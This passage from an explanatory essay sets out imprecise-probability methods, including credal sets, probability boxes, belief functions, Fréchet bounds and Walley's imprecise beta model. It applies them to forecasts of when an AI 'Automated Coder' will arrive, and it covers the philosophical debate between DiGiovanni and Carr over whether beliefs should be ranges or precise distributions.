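Nobody can make a certain profit by betting against these ranges, since a distribution of 65%, 20% and 15% fits all three. But the middle row's lower bound of 5% is too low, because the first and last rows can take up at most 70% + 20% = 90%, which leaves at least 10% for the middle. The forecaster would sell the first bet for £70 and the last for £20. Selling both brings in £90 and requires a £100 payout unless the Automated Coder arrives in the middle period. This is equivalent to buying the middle bet for £10, so the forecaster is already willing to pay £10 for that bet, even though the 5% lower bound implies a maximum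 of £5.

Ranges are coherent when every bound is as tight as the other bounds imply. Raising the 5% bound to 10% makes these ranges coherent. Quaeghebeur makes the same kind of correction in an example with three blood groups. If A and B each have a probability between 1/8 and 3/8, then the probability of O must be between 2/8 and 6/8, so its stated range of 1/8 to 7/8 has to be narrowed.

Neither test checks whether a forecast fits the evidence. A forecaster who answers "0% to 100%" to every question passes both, and so does one who is certain, without evidence, that an Automated Coder will arrive on a particular date.

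### A probability box for the Automated Coder

A probability box is a pair of curves that give lower and upper bounds on the chance of arrival by each date. Two dates are enough to draw a rough one. The chance that something has arrived can't fall as the date gets later, so the 60% lower bound for January 2030 also holds for every later date, and the 70% upper bound also holds for every earlier one. Rounding "nearly 90%" to 90% gives the following box.

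| Date | Lower curve | Upper curve |
|---|---|---|
| August 2026 to December 2029 | 0% | 70% |
| January 2030 | 60% | 70% |
| February 2030 to December 2034 | 60% | 90% |
| January 2035 | 80% | 90% |
| After January 2035 | 80% | 100% |

The dates at which the two curves reach 50% bound the median. The lower curve reaches 50% in January 2030, so the median is no later than that. The upper curve is above 50% from the start, so the box allows a median as early as the date of the forecast. Halstead's own median was January 2029. To exclude very early medians, a forecaster needs another judgement. For example, capping the probability of arrival by January 2028 at 20% (an invented figure) would rule out any median before then.

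Under the box, the chance of arrival between January 2030 and January 2035 is at least 80% − 70% = 10% and at most 90% − 60% = 30%, although the model and Halstead both put it at 20%. The range is wider because the box, like the envelope of Kokotajlo's forecast and the sceptic's, allows combinations that nobody proposed, such as the model's figure for 2030 with Halstead's for 2035. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns that lower and upper probabilities leave out some of the information in a credal set, so it is safer to calculate with the original distributions where they are available and use the box mainly for display.

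A range of probabilities also gives a range of expected values. In the box, the chance of arrival by the end of 2030 is 60% to 90%. The longer training programme in the earlier example is worth 100 without an Automated Coder by then and 20 with one, so its expected value is between 28 and 52. The shorter course is worth 50 if there is no Automated Coder by the end of 2027 and nothing otherwise. If the chance of arrival is zero by the end of 2027 and 90% by the end of 2030, the shorter course has the higher expected value, 50 against 28. If the chance is 70% by the end of 2027 and does not rise before 2031, the longer programme has the higher expected value, 44 against 15. Both curves fit inside the box, so the comparison is indeterminate, meaning that the better option depends on which admissible distribution is used.

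The box is narrow at its two fixed dates because both judgements start from the same model. Lifland's August median was January 2030, so including his forecast would reduce the lower bound for that date from 60% to 50%. Kokotajlo's 90th percentile was April 2030, so his forecast could raise the upper bound for January 2030 to nearly 90%.

These figures are all out of date, because Lifland and colleagues shortened their forecasts in November. They now expect even the harder milestone, a Superhuman AI Researcher, in 2027, so they must also think an Automated Coder is more likely than not by the end of that year, barring a deliberate slowdown. The August box is consistent with this only because it includes no judgement about any date before 2030. Halstead's August distribution is inconsistent with it because its median is January 2029.

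### Other ways to build the set

Forecasters rarely begin with two distributions that bound their beliefs. Three other ways of constructing an imprecise probability start from different kinds of knowledge.

**ε-contamination** suits someone who mostly trusts a model but cannot say what would happen if it were wrong. The forecaster gives a share 1 − ε of the weight to a baseline distribution P and lets the remaining share, ε, follow any distribution at all. For any event A that is neither certain nor impossible:

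lower probability of A = (1 − ε) × P(A)

upper probability of A = (1 − ε) × P(A) + ε

With the model's 70% for January 2030 as the baseline and an invented ε of 20%, the lower probability is 0.8 × 70% = 56% and the upper probability is 56% + 20% = 76%.

Halstead's adjustment can be written in a similar way, with six sevenths of the weight on the model and one seventh on a forecast that gives no chance of arrival before 2030 and a 20% chance by 2035. These weights produce his 60% and 80%. His adjustment corresponds to one particular alternative, while ε-contamination allows every alternative, including absurd ones in which the Automated Coder arrives tomorrow. Halstead thought unknown factors should move the median later. Someone who agrees can exclude alternatives that give a higher chance by 2030 than the model does, which narrows the range from 56–76% to 56–70%.

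The widest range for the survey of AI researchers, 7.5% to 92.5%, also has this form. The baseline is the respondents' average of 50%, and ε is 85%, the share of people who did not reply.

**Belief functions**, which Arthur Dempster and Glenn Shafer developed, suit evidence that narrows the answer to a set of outcomes but no further. In an example from Quaeghebeur, a cheap blood test cannot distinguish group A from group B. Of eight patients, two have group O, one has AB, and five have "A or B". The share with A or O is therefore between 2/8 (if all five have B) and 7/8 (if all five have A).

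A belief function puts weight on sets of outcomes. The lower probability of an event, called its belief, is the total weight on sets that lie wholly inside the event. The upper probability, called its plausibility, is the total weight on sets that overlap with it. Suppose ten forecasters answer in their own words. Four say "before 2030", three say "before 2035", one says "2035 or later" and two have no idea. Arrival before 2030 then has a belief of 40% and a plausibility of 90%. To give a single percentage, somebody would have to decide how likely the three who said "before 2035" think arrival before 2030 is, which they never said.

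**Constraints** suit a forecaster who can defend a few statements but not a whole distribution. The credal set contains every distribution that satisfies all the statements. The probability box is one example, and further statements can narrow it. Suppose the forecaster accepts the 20% that the model and Halstead both give to the five years from 2030 to 2034, and adds that no year in that period is more likely than the year before it. The first two years must then account for at least two fifths of the 20%, or 8%. The lower probability of arrival by January 2032 rises from 60% to 68%, although the forecaster has not given a probability for any single year. The main danger is that the forecaster leaves out something they know, which makes the range too wide.

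The methods overlap. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Imprecise Probabilities*, sets of probabilities can to some extent accommodate approaches that assign intervals to events. Chau and colleagues place ε-contamination, belief functions and probability intervals in one mathematical class, for which the lower probabilities alone are enough to calculate the lowest expected value of any payoff. This shortcut isn't available for a general list of constraints, so the forecaster has to search the set for the worst case, usually with a computer.

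### Why not put weights on the distributions?

A forecaster who is unsure which distribution is right could give each one a probability of being right. The result is a second-order distribution, a probability distribution over probability distributions. But it averages back to a single number:

P(A) = w₁ × P₁(A) + w₂ × P₂(A) + …

The chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 is 65% with equal weights on the model and on Halstead, and 62% with 80% of the weight on Halstead. Either way, the forecaster would price a bet on arrival exactly as if they had considered only one distribution.

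Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, built both kinds of uncertainty into software agents. An agent with a "classical mixture" averages its hypotheses by weight, while one with a "Knightian mixture" keeps them all without weights and judges each action by the worst result that any of them predicts. An agent can keep a credal set without judging by the worst case, because there are other rules for deciding with one.

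Second-order distributions do preserve some information about how strong the evidence is. Quaeghebeur compares a coin flipped twice with one flipped two million times, where each has landed heads half the time. If a forecaster starts by treating every possible bias as equally likely and then learns from the flips, the chance of heads on the next flip is 50% for both coins, but the chance of two heads in a row is 30% for the first coin and 25% for the second. The difference appears only when the forecaster considers more than one flip, and the first arrival of an Automated Coder is like a single flip because it can happen only once.

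A second-order distribution also needs weights, which a forecaster may find just as hard to justify as the original probabilities. A forecaster who can say only that the model deserves between 20% and 80% of the weight gets a range of probabilities from 62% to 68%, which is again a credal set.

### Confidence intervals and other ranges

A 95% confidence interval comes from a method whose intervals would contain the true value in 95% of repeated samples. METR's interval for the acceleration at Anthropic, for example, is a range for a growth rate, not for the probability of an event. The bounds of a credal set have no such percentage, so a lower probability of 60% does not mean the "true" probability has a 95% chance of being higher.

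Data can still help build a credal set. In *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making*, Löhr, Muschalik and colleagues (2026) keep every candidate distribution that gives the data at least α times the probability that the best candidate gives them. If α is 1, only the best candidate remains, and as α approaches 0, the set grows to include every candidate. An α of 0.15 corresponds roughly to a 95% confidence region in large samples. For the two coins, this α gives a range of 4% to 96% after two flips and 49.93% to 50.07% after two million.

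This works well for coins, where the flips are alike and the candidates are easy to list. Someone forecasting when the Automated Coder will arrive has no earlier arrivals to put into the formula, so they have to set most of the bounds by judgement.

Published ranges therefore need an explanation of what they represent. When Lifland and colleagues give a 35% to 65% chance of Top-Expert-Dominating AI before 2028, readers cannot tell from the numbers alone whether each author considers every probability in the range admissible or the authors hold different precise forecasts. In the second case, the range records disagreement, and treating it as a credal set is the reader's own choice.

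### Multiplying ranges

Some important questions ask whether several events will all happen, such as whether an Automated Coder will arrive by January 2030 and superintelligence will follow within three years. The range for the first event is 60% to 70%. The AI Futures Model's original estimate for the second was 43%, and Lifland raised it to 60%, so the range is 43% to 60%. These figures come from different people and different versions of the model, so combining them is only an illustration.

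If the two steps are independent, the chance of both is between 0.60 × 0.43 = 26% and 0.70 × 0.60 = 42%. The upper bound is 1.17 times the lower bound for the first step, 1.40 times for the second, and 1.63 times for both together. These ratios multiply, so each added step with a range of probabilities increases the ratio between the final bounds. If five independent steps each have a probability between 70% and 90%, the chance of all five is between 17% and 59%.

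Independence is a strong assumption, though, and without it the range is much wider. The mathematician Maurice Fréchet worked out what follows from the separate probabilities alone:

max(0, P(A) + P(B) − 1) ≤ P(A and B) ≤ min(P(A), P(B))

With the ranges above, the chance of both steps is anywhere from 3% to 60%. At the low end, fast takeoffs happen almost entirely in futures where the Automated Coder arrives late. At the high end, every fast takeoff follows an early arrival. The AI Futures Model links early arrival with fast takeoff, while Kokotajlo has suggested that early arrival could instead go with a slower takeoff. A planner who is sure that early arrival does not make a fast takeoff less likely can narrow the range to 26% to 60%, which is still twice as wide as the range that assumed independence.

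A better method is for the forecaster to estimate the chance of a fast takeoff given that an Automated Coder has arrived by January 2030. That range can be multiplied by the range for the Automated Coder arriving by then, without assuming that the two events are independent. With a hypothetical estimate of 50% to 70%, the chance of both events would be 30% to 49%.

Ignoring dependence can also make a range too wide. The probability box gave 10% to 30% for arrival between 2030 and 2035, although both of the forecasts behind it gave 20%, because subtracting one range from another treats the two as unrelated. The range of 9 to 48 months from the three-input model's corner cases would likewise shrink if the inputs were linked in certain ways. Methods that calculate with probability boxes can guarantee that the final bounds contain the true distribution if the original bounds did, but the final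 bounds may also include distributions that no real combination of the inputs could produce. When a calculated range looks too wide to be useful, it is worth checking whether the inputs share a cause before concluding that the answer is unknown.

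## Should a belief about AI timelines be a range instead of one distribution?

The question of whether forecasters should hold a range instead of one distribution came up in 2025, in the online discussion of the timelines model behind *AI 2027*. Eli Lifland, who worked on the model, had argued that nobody can forecast timelines without intuitive estimates of several important parameters, and that making those estimates and publishing the results is still worthwhile. Anthony DiGiovanni, a researcher at the Center on Long-Term Risk, which studies worst-case outcomes from advanced AI, replied that forecasters should not make their distributions more precise than their reasons justify.

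DiGiovanni gave the example of a modeller who is unsure whether the median for some input should be 40 or 50. The modeller may have no reason to prefer either, or may have reasons on both sides and no way to tell which are stronger. DiGiovanni would keep 40, 50 and every number in between instead of picking one.

Lifland agreed that nobody can estimate the parameters with high precision, and he expected disagreement to last. He did not think this counted against the work, because the model offered a new framework for thinking about timelines and putting numbers on beliefs had made the reasoning behind *AI 2027* more transparent than a purely verbal account would have. DiGiovanni conceded that the model's structure was valuable and clearly explained, that beliefs about AI should still be probabilistic, and that no exact rule fixes how much precision is too much. DiGiovanni also thought some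 intuitions were good enough to use. For example, given a choice between 2030 and 2060 for the median, DiGiovanni thought AI was advancing too fast for 2060 to be reasonable.

DiGiovanni suspected that the two meant different things by "high precision", so they may have agreed on less than it seemed. Even a very wide distribution has one exact number at its centre, and DiGiovanni objected to that exactness. Another participant complained that this amounted to refusing to state a median for any unprecedented event. DiGiovanni answered that no sharp line separates precedented from unprecedented events, and that a range should widen gradually as an event becomes less like anything before it.

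How much imprecision matters depends on the input. In the three-input model of August 2026, raising the target uplift from 40 to 50 would delay the Automated Coder by less than two months. But a range of 0.9 to 1.1 for r leaves open whether software progress would speed up or slow down.

### Evidence that does not single out a number

The philosopher James Joyce defended ranges in 2010 with the example of a mystery coin. Carr (2019) discusses the example in *Imprecise evidence without imprecise credences* (a credence is a degree of belief) and rejects it as an argument for ranges. The coin comes from a factory that can make coins of any bias, and nobody knows the bias of this one. A 50% chance of heads seems natural, and the usual justification is to treat every bias as equally likely.

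That assumption makes every number of heads in 100 tosses, from 0 to 100, equally likely. The chance of fewer than 17 heads is then 17/101, or 16.8%, slightly more than the 16.7% chance that a fair die lands on one. Anyone who reaches 50% in this way must therefore think it a mistake to bet $100 on the die instead of on fewer than 17 heads. Joyce doubts that a person who knows nothing about the coin has grounds for such a fine judgement. He recommends a credal set that includes every chance of heads the evidence leaves open, which in this case may be everything from 0% to 100%.

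With AI, the problem is more often that there is plenty of evidence but it conflicts. DiGiovanni (2025), in *Should you go with your best guess?*, asks whether working for a pause in AI development would lower the risk of an existential catastrophe, such as human extinction. A pause could give safety research time to catch up and institutions time to prepare. It could also come too early, when AI systems are so unlike the later, dangerous ones that safety work on them would be of little use. Chips and better methods could accumulate during the pause, and the developers who obeyed it might be the careful ones. Even after a lot of thought, a person might be unable to say whether a pause is more likely to lower the risk than to raise it, less likely, or equally likely. DiGiovanni offers this as an illustration and is not confident that beliefs about a pause should take this form.

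A small piece of new evidence can distinguish "exactly as likely" from "I can't say", which are easy to confuse. Suppose the person gives some weight to the nearly 34,000 signatures on an open letter calling for a pause, and the number then rises to 40,000. Someone who was at exactly 50% should now think a pause is more likely to help than to harm, because even slight evidence breaks a tie, but someone who couldn't compare the two sides before probably still can't. Philosophers call the extra evidence a "mild sweetening".

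A range behaves the same way. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of a pause lowering the risk is 40% to 70%, and that the extra signatures are 1.1 times as likely if a pause would lower the risk as if it would raise it. Updating every distribution in the set moves the range to 42–72%, which still includes 50%, while a precise 50% becomes 52%. Raising the lower end from 40% to 50% would take evidence with a likelihood ratio of 1.5 in favour of the pause, while bringing the upper end down from 70% to 50% would take a ratio of 2.3 against it. So the range also shows that the person is closer to concluding that a pause would lower the risk than that it would raise it.

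The example is good evidence that such people are not precisely indifferent, but a range of credences is only one possible explanation. Carr points out that people often don't know their own credences. Someone with a credence of 53% who can sense it only to within ten points would not notice a two-point shift and would report feeling just as undecided as before.

The two explanations have different implications for research. A person with a precise belief who studies the tractable parts of AI takeoff should expect to get a better estimate of whether a pause helps. But on DiGiovanni's account, the question may stay unsettled because it still depends on the parts that nobody can study.

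### Equal weight to what?

Forecasters who want a neutral probability often use the principle of indifference, which gives possibilities equal probability when there is no reason to think one more likely than another. This works for a die, but it can give different answers when there are several natural ways to describe a problem.

The philosopher Bas van Fraassen imagined a factory that makes cubes with sides between 0 and 1 metre long. With no other information, how likely is a cube to have a side of half a metre or less? Spreading probability evenly over the length of the side gives 1/2. But a side of half a metre means a face of a quarter of a square metre, so spreading probability evenly over the area of a face gives 1/4, and spreading it over volume gives 1/8. In general, an even spread over the kth power of the side gives

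chance = (1/2)^k

Since k can be any positive number, the principle can produce any probability between 0 and 1.

Timeline models have the same problem. Suppose a forecaster accepts the August values for present and target uplift (2 and 20) but knows only that the doubling time is between 2.5 and 10 months (a range invented for illustration). The Automated Coder arrives within about 21 months if the doubling time is 5 months or less.

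| Quantity with evenly spread probability | Chance of arrival within 21 months |
|---|---|
| Months per doubling | 33% |
| Logarithm of months per doubling | 50% |
| Doublings per year | 67% |

All three rows describe the same ignorance about the same quantity. Jesse Clifton, who wrote most of an appendix to DiGiovanni's essay, considers applying the principle only to whatever explains everything else. That might work for the starting conditions of a physical system, but months per doubling and doublings per year are two ways of writing one number, and neither explains the other. Averaging over all the descriptions also fails, at least for the cubes, because probability can't be spread evenly over an infinite list of powers.

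The difficulty returns if a forecaster reduces a range to a single number by taking the middle. In the three-input model, the corner cases put the Automated Coder 9 to 48 months away, and the middle of that range is about 29 months. Putting the middle of each input's range into the equation instead gives 17 months.

A precise forecaster can still choose a number by judgement without claiming that it is neutral. The examples count only against treating equal weights as a safe default when a forecaster has no basis for judgement.

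### Where should the range end?

Anyone who rejects a probability of 55% as arbitrary has to explain why their range runs from 40% to 70% and not from 41% to 70%. Carr makes this objection with an example from the philosopher Adam Elga, in which a stranger pulls a tube of toothpaste out of a bag, then a live jellyfish, then a travel-sized tube of toothpaste. No single probability that the next object will be toothpaste seems right, but it is also hard to see what in the evidence would favour a range of 20% to 80% over one of 20% to 80.001%.

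If a defender of ranges says that both are reasonable, a defender of precise beliefs can say the same about several precise numbers, and the complaint about arbitrariness no longer favours ranges. Another answer is to use the range 0% to 100% whenever the objective chances are unknown. They almost always are, so under this rule no forecaster could say that an Automated Coder is more likely than not to arrive by 2100.

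The best answer is that the ends of the range are vague. Nobody can name the exact number of grains that turns a pile of sand into a heap, yet three grains are clearly not a heap and a million clearly are. Similarly, 55% may be clearly inside the range and 95% clearly outside it, with no fact about whether 41% is in or out. On this view, which DiGiovanni holds, exact ends are a simplification that makes calculation possible. DiGiovanni admits that choosing them is partly arbitrary but argues that a range is still less arbitrary than a single number.

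This seems right about the consequences of an error, though a range has two arbitrary numbers where a point has one. Suppose a plan is worth carrying out only if the chance of early arrival is above 55%. Moving a precise estimate from 54% to 56% reverses the verdict, whereas moving the lower end of a range by the same amount only changes it from "unsettled" to "carry it out". Reversing the verdict would require the whole range to move from one side of 55% to the other, so small arbitrary choices can change what a range implies but can't reverse it.

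Carr replies that vagueness leads back to precise beliefs. If some probabilities fit the evidence better than others, with no sharp cut-off, the natural way to represent this is to give each one a weight, which might be large in the middle of the range and very small near the edge. But then the range adds nothing beyond the weights. The weights look just like a person's credences about which probability the evidence supports, and anyone who has those credences can average them and act on the result. Carr does not claim that defenders of ranges have no other reply.

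DiGiovanni does not accept the weights, which are usually as hard to choose as the first probability. In an online comment, DiGiovanni describes a forecaster whose range is 10% to 40%, with some reasons favouring numbers near 10% and others numbers near 40%. The forecaster can't say which group of reasons is stronger. Averaging to 25% would treat them as equally strong, which the forecaster does not believe.

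People usually have a hunch about which end of the range is more plausible, and would name a number if forced to. DiGiovanni accepts that the hunch is evidence but denies that it has to settle the belief, since intuitions about unfamiliar subjects can be biased. Precise intuitions have a good record in geopolitics. Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2018) found in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* that coarsening 888,328 forecasts made them less accurate, and *Introducing AI 2027* reports that Lifland ranks first in a RAND forecasting programme. DiGiovanni doubts whether skill at such questions carries over to events as unfamiliar as the arrival of superintelligence.

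### Being unsure what to believe

Carr proposes that people facing unclear evidence should have precise credences and also be uncertain whether those credences are right. In August 2026, the AI Futures Model gave a 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030, and Brendan Halstead gave 60%. A reader with a credal set keeps both probabilities. A reader who follows Carr might have a credence of 65% that an Automated Coder arrives by January 2030, and also think the evidence is equally likely to support 60% or 70%. The second reader is just as modest about the evidence but can still price a bet.

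Carr uses this to answer the charge that a precise credence implies more information than the evidence contains. Someone can have a 50% credence in heads without believing that the mystery coin is fair. Suppose the first three tosses all land heads. A person who started by treating every bias as equally likely should now give heads an 80% chance on the next toss, while a person who knows that the coin is fair should stay at 50%. Both started with a 50% credence in heads, but they had different beliefs about the coin's bias. On Carr's view, the exact number describes the believer and adds no information about the coin.

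The same reasoning answers Joyce's comparison with the die. The person with the 50% credence would rather bet on fewer than 17 heads but can doubt that the evidence justifies that preference, so they don't have to call the other bet a clear mistake.

Carr argues that even if the evidence sometimes supports no exact probability, and so there is no right number to be unsure about, as a defender of ranges might say, it doesn't follow that beliefs should be ranges. Suppose I promise to pay you £100 if you wear neon yellow trousers to a lecture, and you arrive in trousers that are borderline neon yellow. It is indeterminate whether I owe you the money, but it would be absurd to conclude that I must pay you indeterminately, "perhaps by hiding £100 somewhere near you". Likewise, when it is indeterminate which precise credence is right, it doesn't follow that you should have an indeterminate credence.

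This is a good argument against inferring directly from unclear evidence that we must hold ranges, but the analogy gives weaker support to the claim that beliefs should be precise. I must either pay or not pay, whereas with beliefs I may also be able to suspend judgement on the comparison. Carr thinks a credence well away from 0% and 100% already is suspended judgement. DiGiovanni disagrees, because a person at 65% has still judged arrival to be more likely than heads on a fair coin.

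Carr's proposal also cannot help a modeller find the number, because in unclear cases Carr advises being unsure which number is rational. A modeller torn between 40 and 50 would learn that picking one is allowed, but would have no more reason than before to pick either.

### Does every choice reveal a precise belief?

The AI researcher Nate Soares has argued that every decision is a kind of bet. People can keep their options open and gather more information, but eventually they have to act, which requires turning their uncertainty into a choice. If so, the choice seems to reveal a precise belief even in a person who claims to have only a range.

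However, one choice reveals very little about a person's belief. In the earlier example of the two training programmes for safety researchers, the longer programme had an expected value of 100 − 80p, where p is the chance of an Automated Coder by the end of 2030, and the shorter course had one of 45, so the longer programme is better if p is below about 69%. Somebody who chooses it on these grounds reveals only that they put p below about 69%, which fits a precise 30%, a precise 60% or a range from 30% to 60%.

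The person may also have chosen for other reasons. DiGiovanni distinguishes beliefs about which option has the better consequences overall from beliefs about what to do. Someone who can't tell whether a pause would lower existential risk could still support or oppose it because of a promise, a moral rule or a duty to people alive now. In that case, we couldn't infer a probability from their choice.

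Pinning down a single number from behaviour takes a complete pattern of choices, and that is what representation theorems assume. The statistician Leonard Savage proved that if a person's preferences satisfy certain axioms, the person chooses as if maximising expected value under one probability distribution. (Strictly, the theorem concerns utility, a measure of how much the person wants each outcome.) A similar theorem applies directly to judgements about which of two events is likelier. The main conditions are these:

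- **Transitivity.** If A is likelier than B and B is likelier than C, then A is likelier than C.
- **Completeness.** For any A and B, A is likelier than B, less likely, or exactly as likely.
- **Boundedness.** Nothing is less likely than an impossible event or likelier than a certain one.
- **Separability.** If neither B nor C can happen together with A, then "A or B" is likelier than "A or C" exactly when B is likelier than C.

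If the judgements also meet a technical condition on continuity, exactly one probability distribution matches them all. But a person who can't compare the two effects of a pause violates completeness, so the theorem doesn't apply to them. The philosopher Richard Bradley showed that, without completeness, a set of distributions represents the person's judgements as long as their comparisons could be extended consistently to the missing ones and a technical condition holds. The person then judges A at least as likely as B exactly when every distribution in the set gives A at least as high a probability as B.

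The theorems therefore show what follows from completeness, but not that a rational person must satisfy it, which is the point in dispute. An "as if" representation also doesn't establish what somebody actually believes. Carr notes that it would under interpretivism, a popular view that people's beliefs are whatever best explains and justifies their behaviour. If rational people always acted as though they had precise credences, interpretivists would have no use for ranges. But interpretivism can also support ranges, because, as the philosopher Alan Hájek and the psychologist Michael Smithson point out, a finite person's dispositions to act can never single out one distribution; many will fit equally well. Carr finds this argument compelling, but thinks it shows only that ranges can describe people well, not that unclear evidence obliges anyone to have them.

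### What the complete class theorem rules out

Defenders of precise beliefs also appeal to the complete class theorem, which goes back to the statistician Abraham Wald. It compares policies by their results instead of relying on axioms about preference. Under certain technical conditions, a policy that doesn't maximise expected value under any probability distribution is dominated, meaning that some other policy does at least as well in every possible case and better in at least one.

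Here is an invented example, with the value of three options for a safety programme.

| Option | Automated Coder by the end of 2030 | No Automated Coder by then |
|---|---|---|
| Train new researchers | 20 | 100 |
| Hire experienced researchers | 60 | 50 |
| Run a part-time course | 30 | 60 |

Tossing a fair coin to choose between the first two options has an expected value of 40 if the Automated Coder arrives and 75 if it doesn't. The part-time course is worse in both cases, so no probability of arrival makes it the best option. Training is best if the chance of arrival is below 56%, and hiring is best above that.

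The theorem gives a reason to reject the part-time course, but none for choosing between the other two, because that depends on the probability. A person whose range is 40% to 70% can choose either and still maximise expected value under some distribution in the range. Because the theorem is only about what people choose, it does not require them to adopt a single distribution or specify which one they should adopt.

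Critics of ranges have a better case when there are several choices. Suppose the same person judges every option by its lowest expected value across the range. A bet that pays £100 if the Automated Coder arrives by the end of 2030 scores £40, and a bet that pays £100 if it doesn't scores £30. Tossing a fair coin to decide between them scores £50, because the chance of winning is one half whatever the chance of arrival.

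Now suppose someone adds a guaranteed £1 to each bet, picks one at random, and offers the person a choice between that bet and the coin toss. The person always chooses the toss, valuing it at £50 and the bet at £41 or £31, and so expects £50. Always taking the bet would give an expected £51 whether or not the Automated Coder arrives. No precise forecaster would make this mistake, since at any probability at least one of the improved bets is worth more than the toss. Elga makes a related argument with two bets offered in sequence.

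DiGiovanni replies to arguments of this kind that people with ranges can consider the whole sequence of choices instead of treating each one separately. In this example, someone who compares complete plans in advance will see that always taking the bet scores 51 and always tossing the coin scores 50. Following the better plan avoids the loss, but when the offer arrives, the person has to take a bet that now scores 41 and refuse a toss that scores 50. A precise forecaster never has to choose between following the plan and following the rule. This is a real advantage of precise beliefs, but it concerns consistency over time and is no reason to think that any particular number fits the evidence.

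Critics often say that people with precise beliefs make better decisions, but this argument has a similar gap. DiGiovanni asks how anyone would measure that for choices whose results are still unknown. Avoiding dominated policies is a fair test, but very many beliefs pass it. Average performance is a stricter test, but an average needs weights on the possible futures, and those weights are themselves a precise belief. Using past performance avoids this problem only if the past is a good guide to the future, which people dispute for advanced AI.

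### Believing, reporting and computing

The arguments so far permit either kind of belief, because unclear evidence does not require a range and the theorems do not require a single distribution. For an input like r, where published estimates differ and nobody can rank them, a range seems the more honest description of what forecasters know. But much of the disagreement between Lifland and DiGiovanni was about what forecasters should publish, which can differ from what they should believe.

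Someone with a precise belief may have good reason to report a range, because a single output doesn't show readers who weigh the evidence differently what the model gives for their own inputs. Someone whose belief is a range may also publish one run of a model to show how it works. DiGiovanni worried that readers would mistake the illustration for the author's belief, but a plain label can prevent that.

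Lifland's transparency argument for publishing numbers and equations applies equally to ranges. A modeller can publish the same model with two or three values for each input that nobody can settle, such as 1.04, 2 and 4 for present uplift. Readers can then see which inputs the modeller had reasons to set at a single number.

Carr accepts that no human mind can distinguish a credence of 0.8 from one of 0.8000000000000001, and that ranges may describe human psychology better than exact numbers do. But this psychological limit would exist even if the evidence always supported one exact probability.

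Computing with ranges also takes far more computation than using single distributions. If each of the 33 parameters in the AI Futures Model had just a low and a high value, there would be 2^33, or about 8.6 billion, combinations. Trying them all at one run a second would take 272 years, and would still miss any extreme results that occur at values in between. A Monte Carlo simulation with one distribution for each parameter needs only a few thousand runs. So even a forecaster who believes in ranges will usually compute with a single distribution first, find the few inputs that matter most, and rerun the model with other values for those. The forecaster can use the single distribution as an approximation without believing it.

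## Can a range learn from evidence, and can it be scored?

Forecasters need to revise their beliefs about AI as evidence comes in, and readers need to check how good the forecasts were. If a belief is a single probability distribution, forecasters can revise it with Bayes' rule and readers can check it with a scoring rule. Both methods have problems when the belief is a range.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the standard way to update a credal set is the one used earlier for the belief about a pause: apply Bayes' rule to each distribution separately. In terms of odds, the rule is:

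new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. The August range for an Automated Coder by January 2030 is 60% to 70%. Suppose some new result is twice as likely if the Automated Coder arrives by then as if it doesn't (an invented ratio). That doubles the odds, from 1.5 to 3 at the lower end and from 2.33 to 4.67 at the upper end, so the range becomes 75% to 82%.

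The likelihood ratio of the evidence may also differ between distributions. If the result has a likelihood ratio of 1 under the 60% distribution and 3 under the 70% one, the range widens to 60–87.5%.

This rule removes a distribution only if it gave the evidence no chance. A distribution that gave the evidence a 1% chance stays in the set beside one that gave it 50%. If a forecaster had instead given the two equal weights, updating on the evidence would have reduced the first one's weight to about 2%. Forecasters can drop distributions that predict much worse than the best one, as Löhr and colleagues do, but they must then choose a cut-off.

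### Seventy years without success

Peter Walley's imprecise beta model shows a credal set learning from repeated trials. It starts from the beta distribution, a standard way to describe uncertainty about an unknown chance of success. The distribution has two settings: t, the initial estimate of that chance, and s, the number of trials that the initial estimate is worth. After k successes in n trials, the chance of success on the next trial is:

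(k + s × t) / (n + s)

Walley fixes s and lets t take any value between 0 and 1, which gives the range

k / (n + s) to (k + s) / (n + s)

With no trials the range is 0% to 100%. Its width is s / (n + s), so it narrows with every trial, whatever the result.

AI research is about 70 years old, counting from the Dartmouth workshop of 1956. If each year counts as a failed trial and s is 2, the chance of success next year is between 0% and 2.8% (2/72). For the next ten years, the range is 0% to 23%. The lower end stays at zero until the first success, so the model can never support a claim that a first success is likely.

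Years of AI research make poor trials because the model treats them all alike. A year in the 1960s, with few researchers and slow computers, counts as much as 2026. The model also ignores partial progress, so a year when AI takes over much of a programmer's work counts as the same failure as a year when it can barely play draughts. Counting effort instead of time can change the answer a lot. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the computing power used in AI has doubled 35 times without success and will double twice more next year. If each doubling is a trial, the upper end for next year rises from 2.8% to 10%. Splitting the years into months leaves the upper end at 2.8%.

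Tom Davidson's 2021 report on "semi-informative priors", for Open Philanthropy, was an early study of how AI timelines vary with such choices. (A prior is a probability distribution before updating on the evidence in question.) Davidson deliberately ignored most of what people know about AI and estimated timelines from the record of failure alone. He varied the chance of success on the first trial, the starting date, and whether he counted trials in years, research effort or computing power. His central estimate was an 8% chance that, by 2036, AI could do virtually any cognitive task as well and as cheaply as a human. Other inputs he found plausible gave estimates from 1% to 18%.

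The starting point still matters after later evidence about AI comes in. If that evidence were 20 times as likely in a world where such AI arrives by 2036 as in one where it doesn't (an invented ratio), Davidson's 1% would become 17% and his 18% would become 81%.

### Ranges that never narrow

Walley's model learns because s is fixed. The larger s is, the more data it takes to move the initial estimate. After 1,000 heads in 1,000 tosses, the model with s = 2 puts the chance of another head between 99.8% and 100%, but a distribution that started near zero with an s of a million still puts it at about 0.1%. If s has no upper limit, the set always contains distributions that have hardly responded to the data, so the range stays at 0% to 100% however many tosses are observed.

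Philosophers call this belief inertia. It also affects claims about single events. Suppose a forecaster's range for early arrival includes every probability between 0% and 100%, and then evidence appears that favors early arrival with a likelihood ratio of a million. A distribution that gave early arrival a one-in-a-billion chance now gives it only 0.1%, and the set contains others that started even lower.

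The problem is awkward for people who adopt ranges to respect the evidence. In *Imprecise Bayesianism and Global Belief Inertia*, Vallinder considers the view that a credal set should include every distribution compatible with the evidence. Someone with no evidence must then include all distributions, even ones that evidence would barely change, and so cannot learn. Excluding those distributions restores learning, but the forecaster had no evidence against them. *Evidentialism, Inertia, and Imprecise Probability* describes this as a dilemma for evidentialists, who hold that beliefs should reflect only the evidence.

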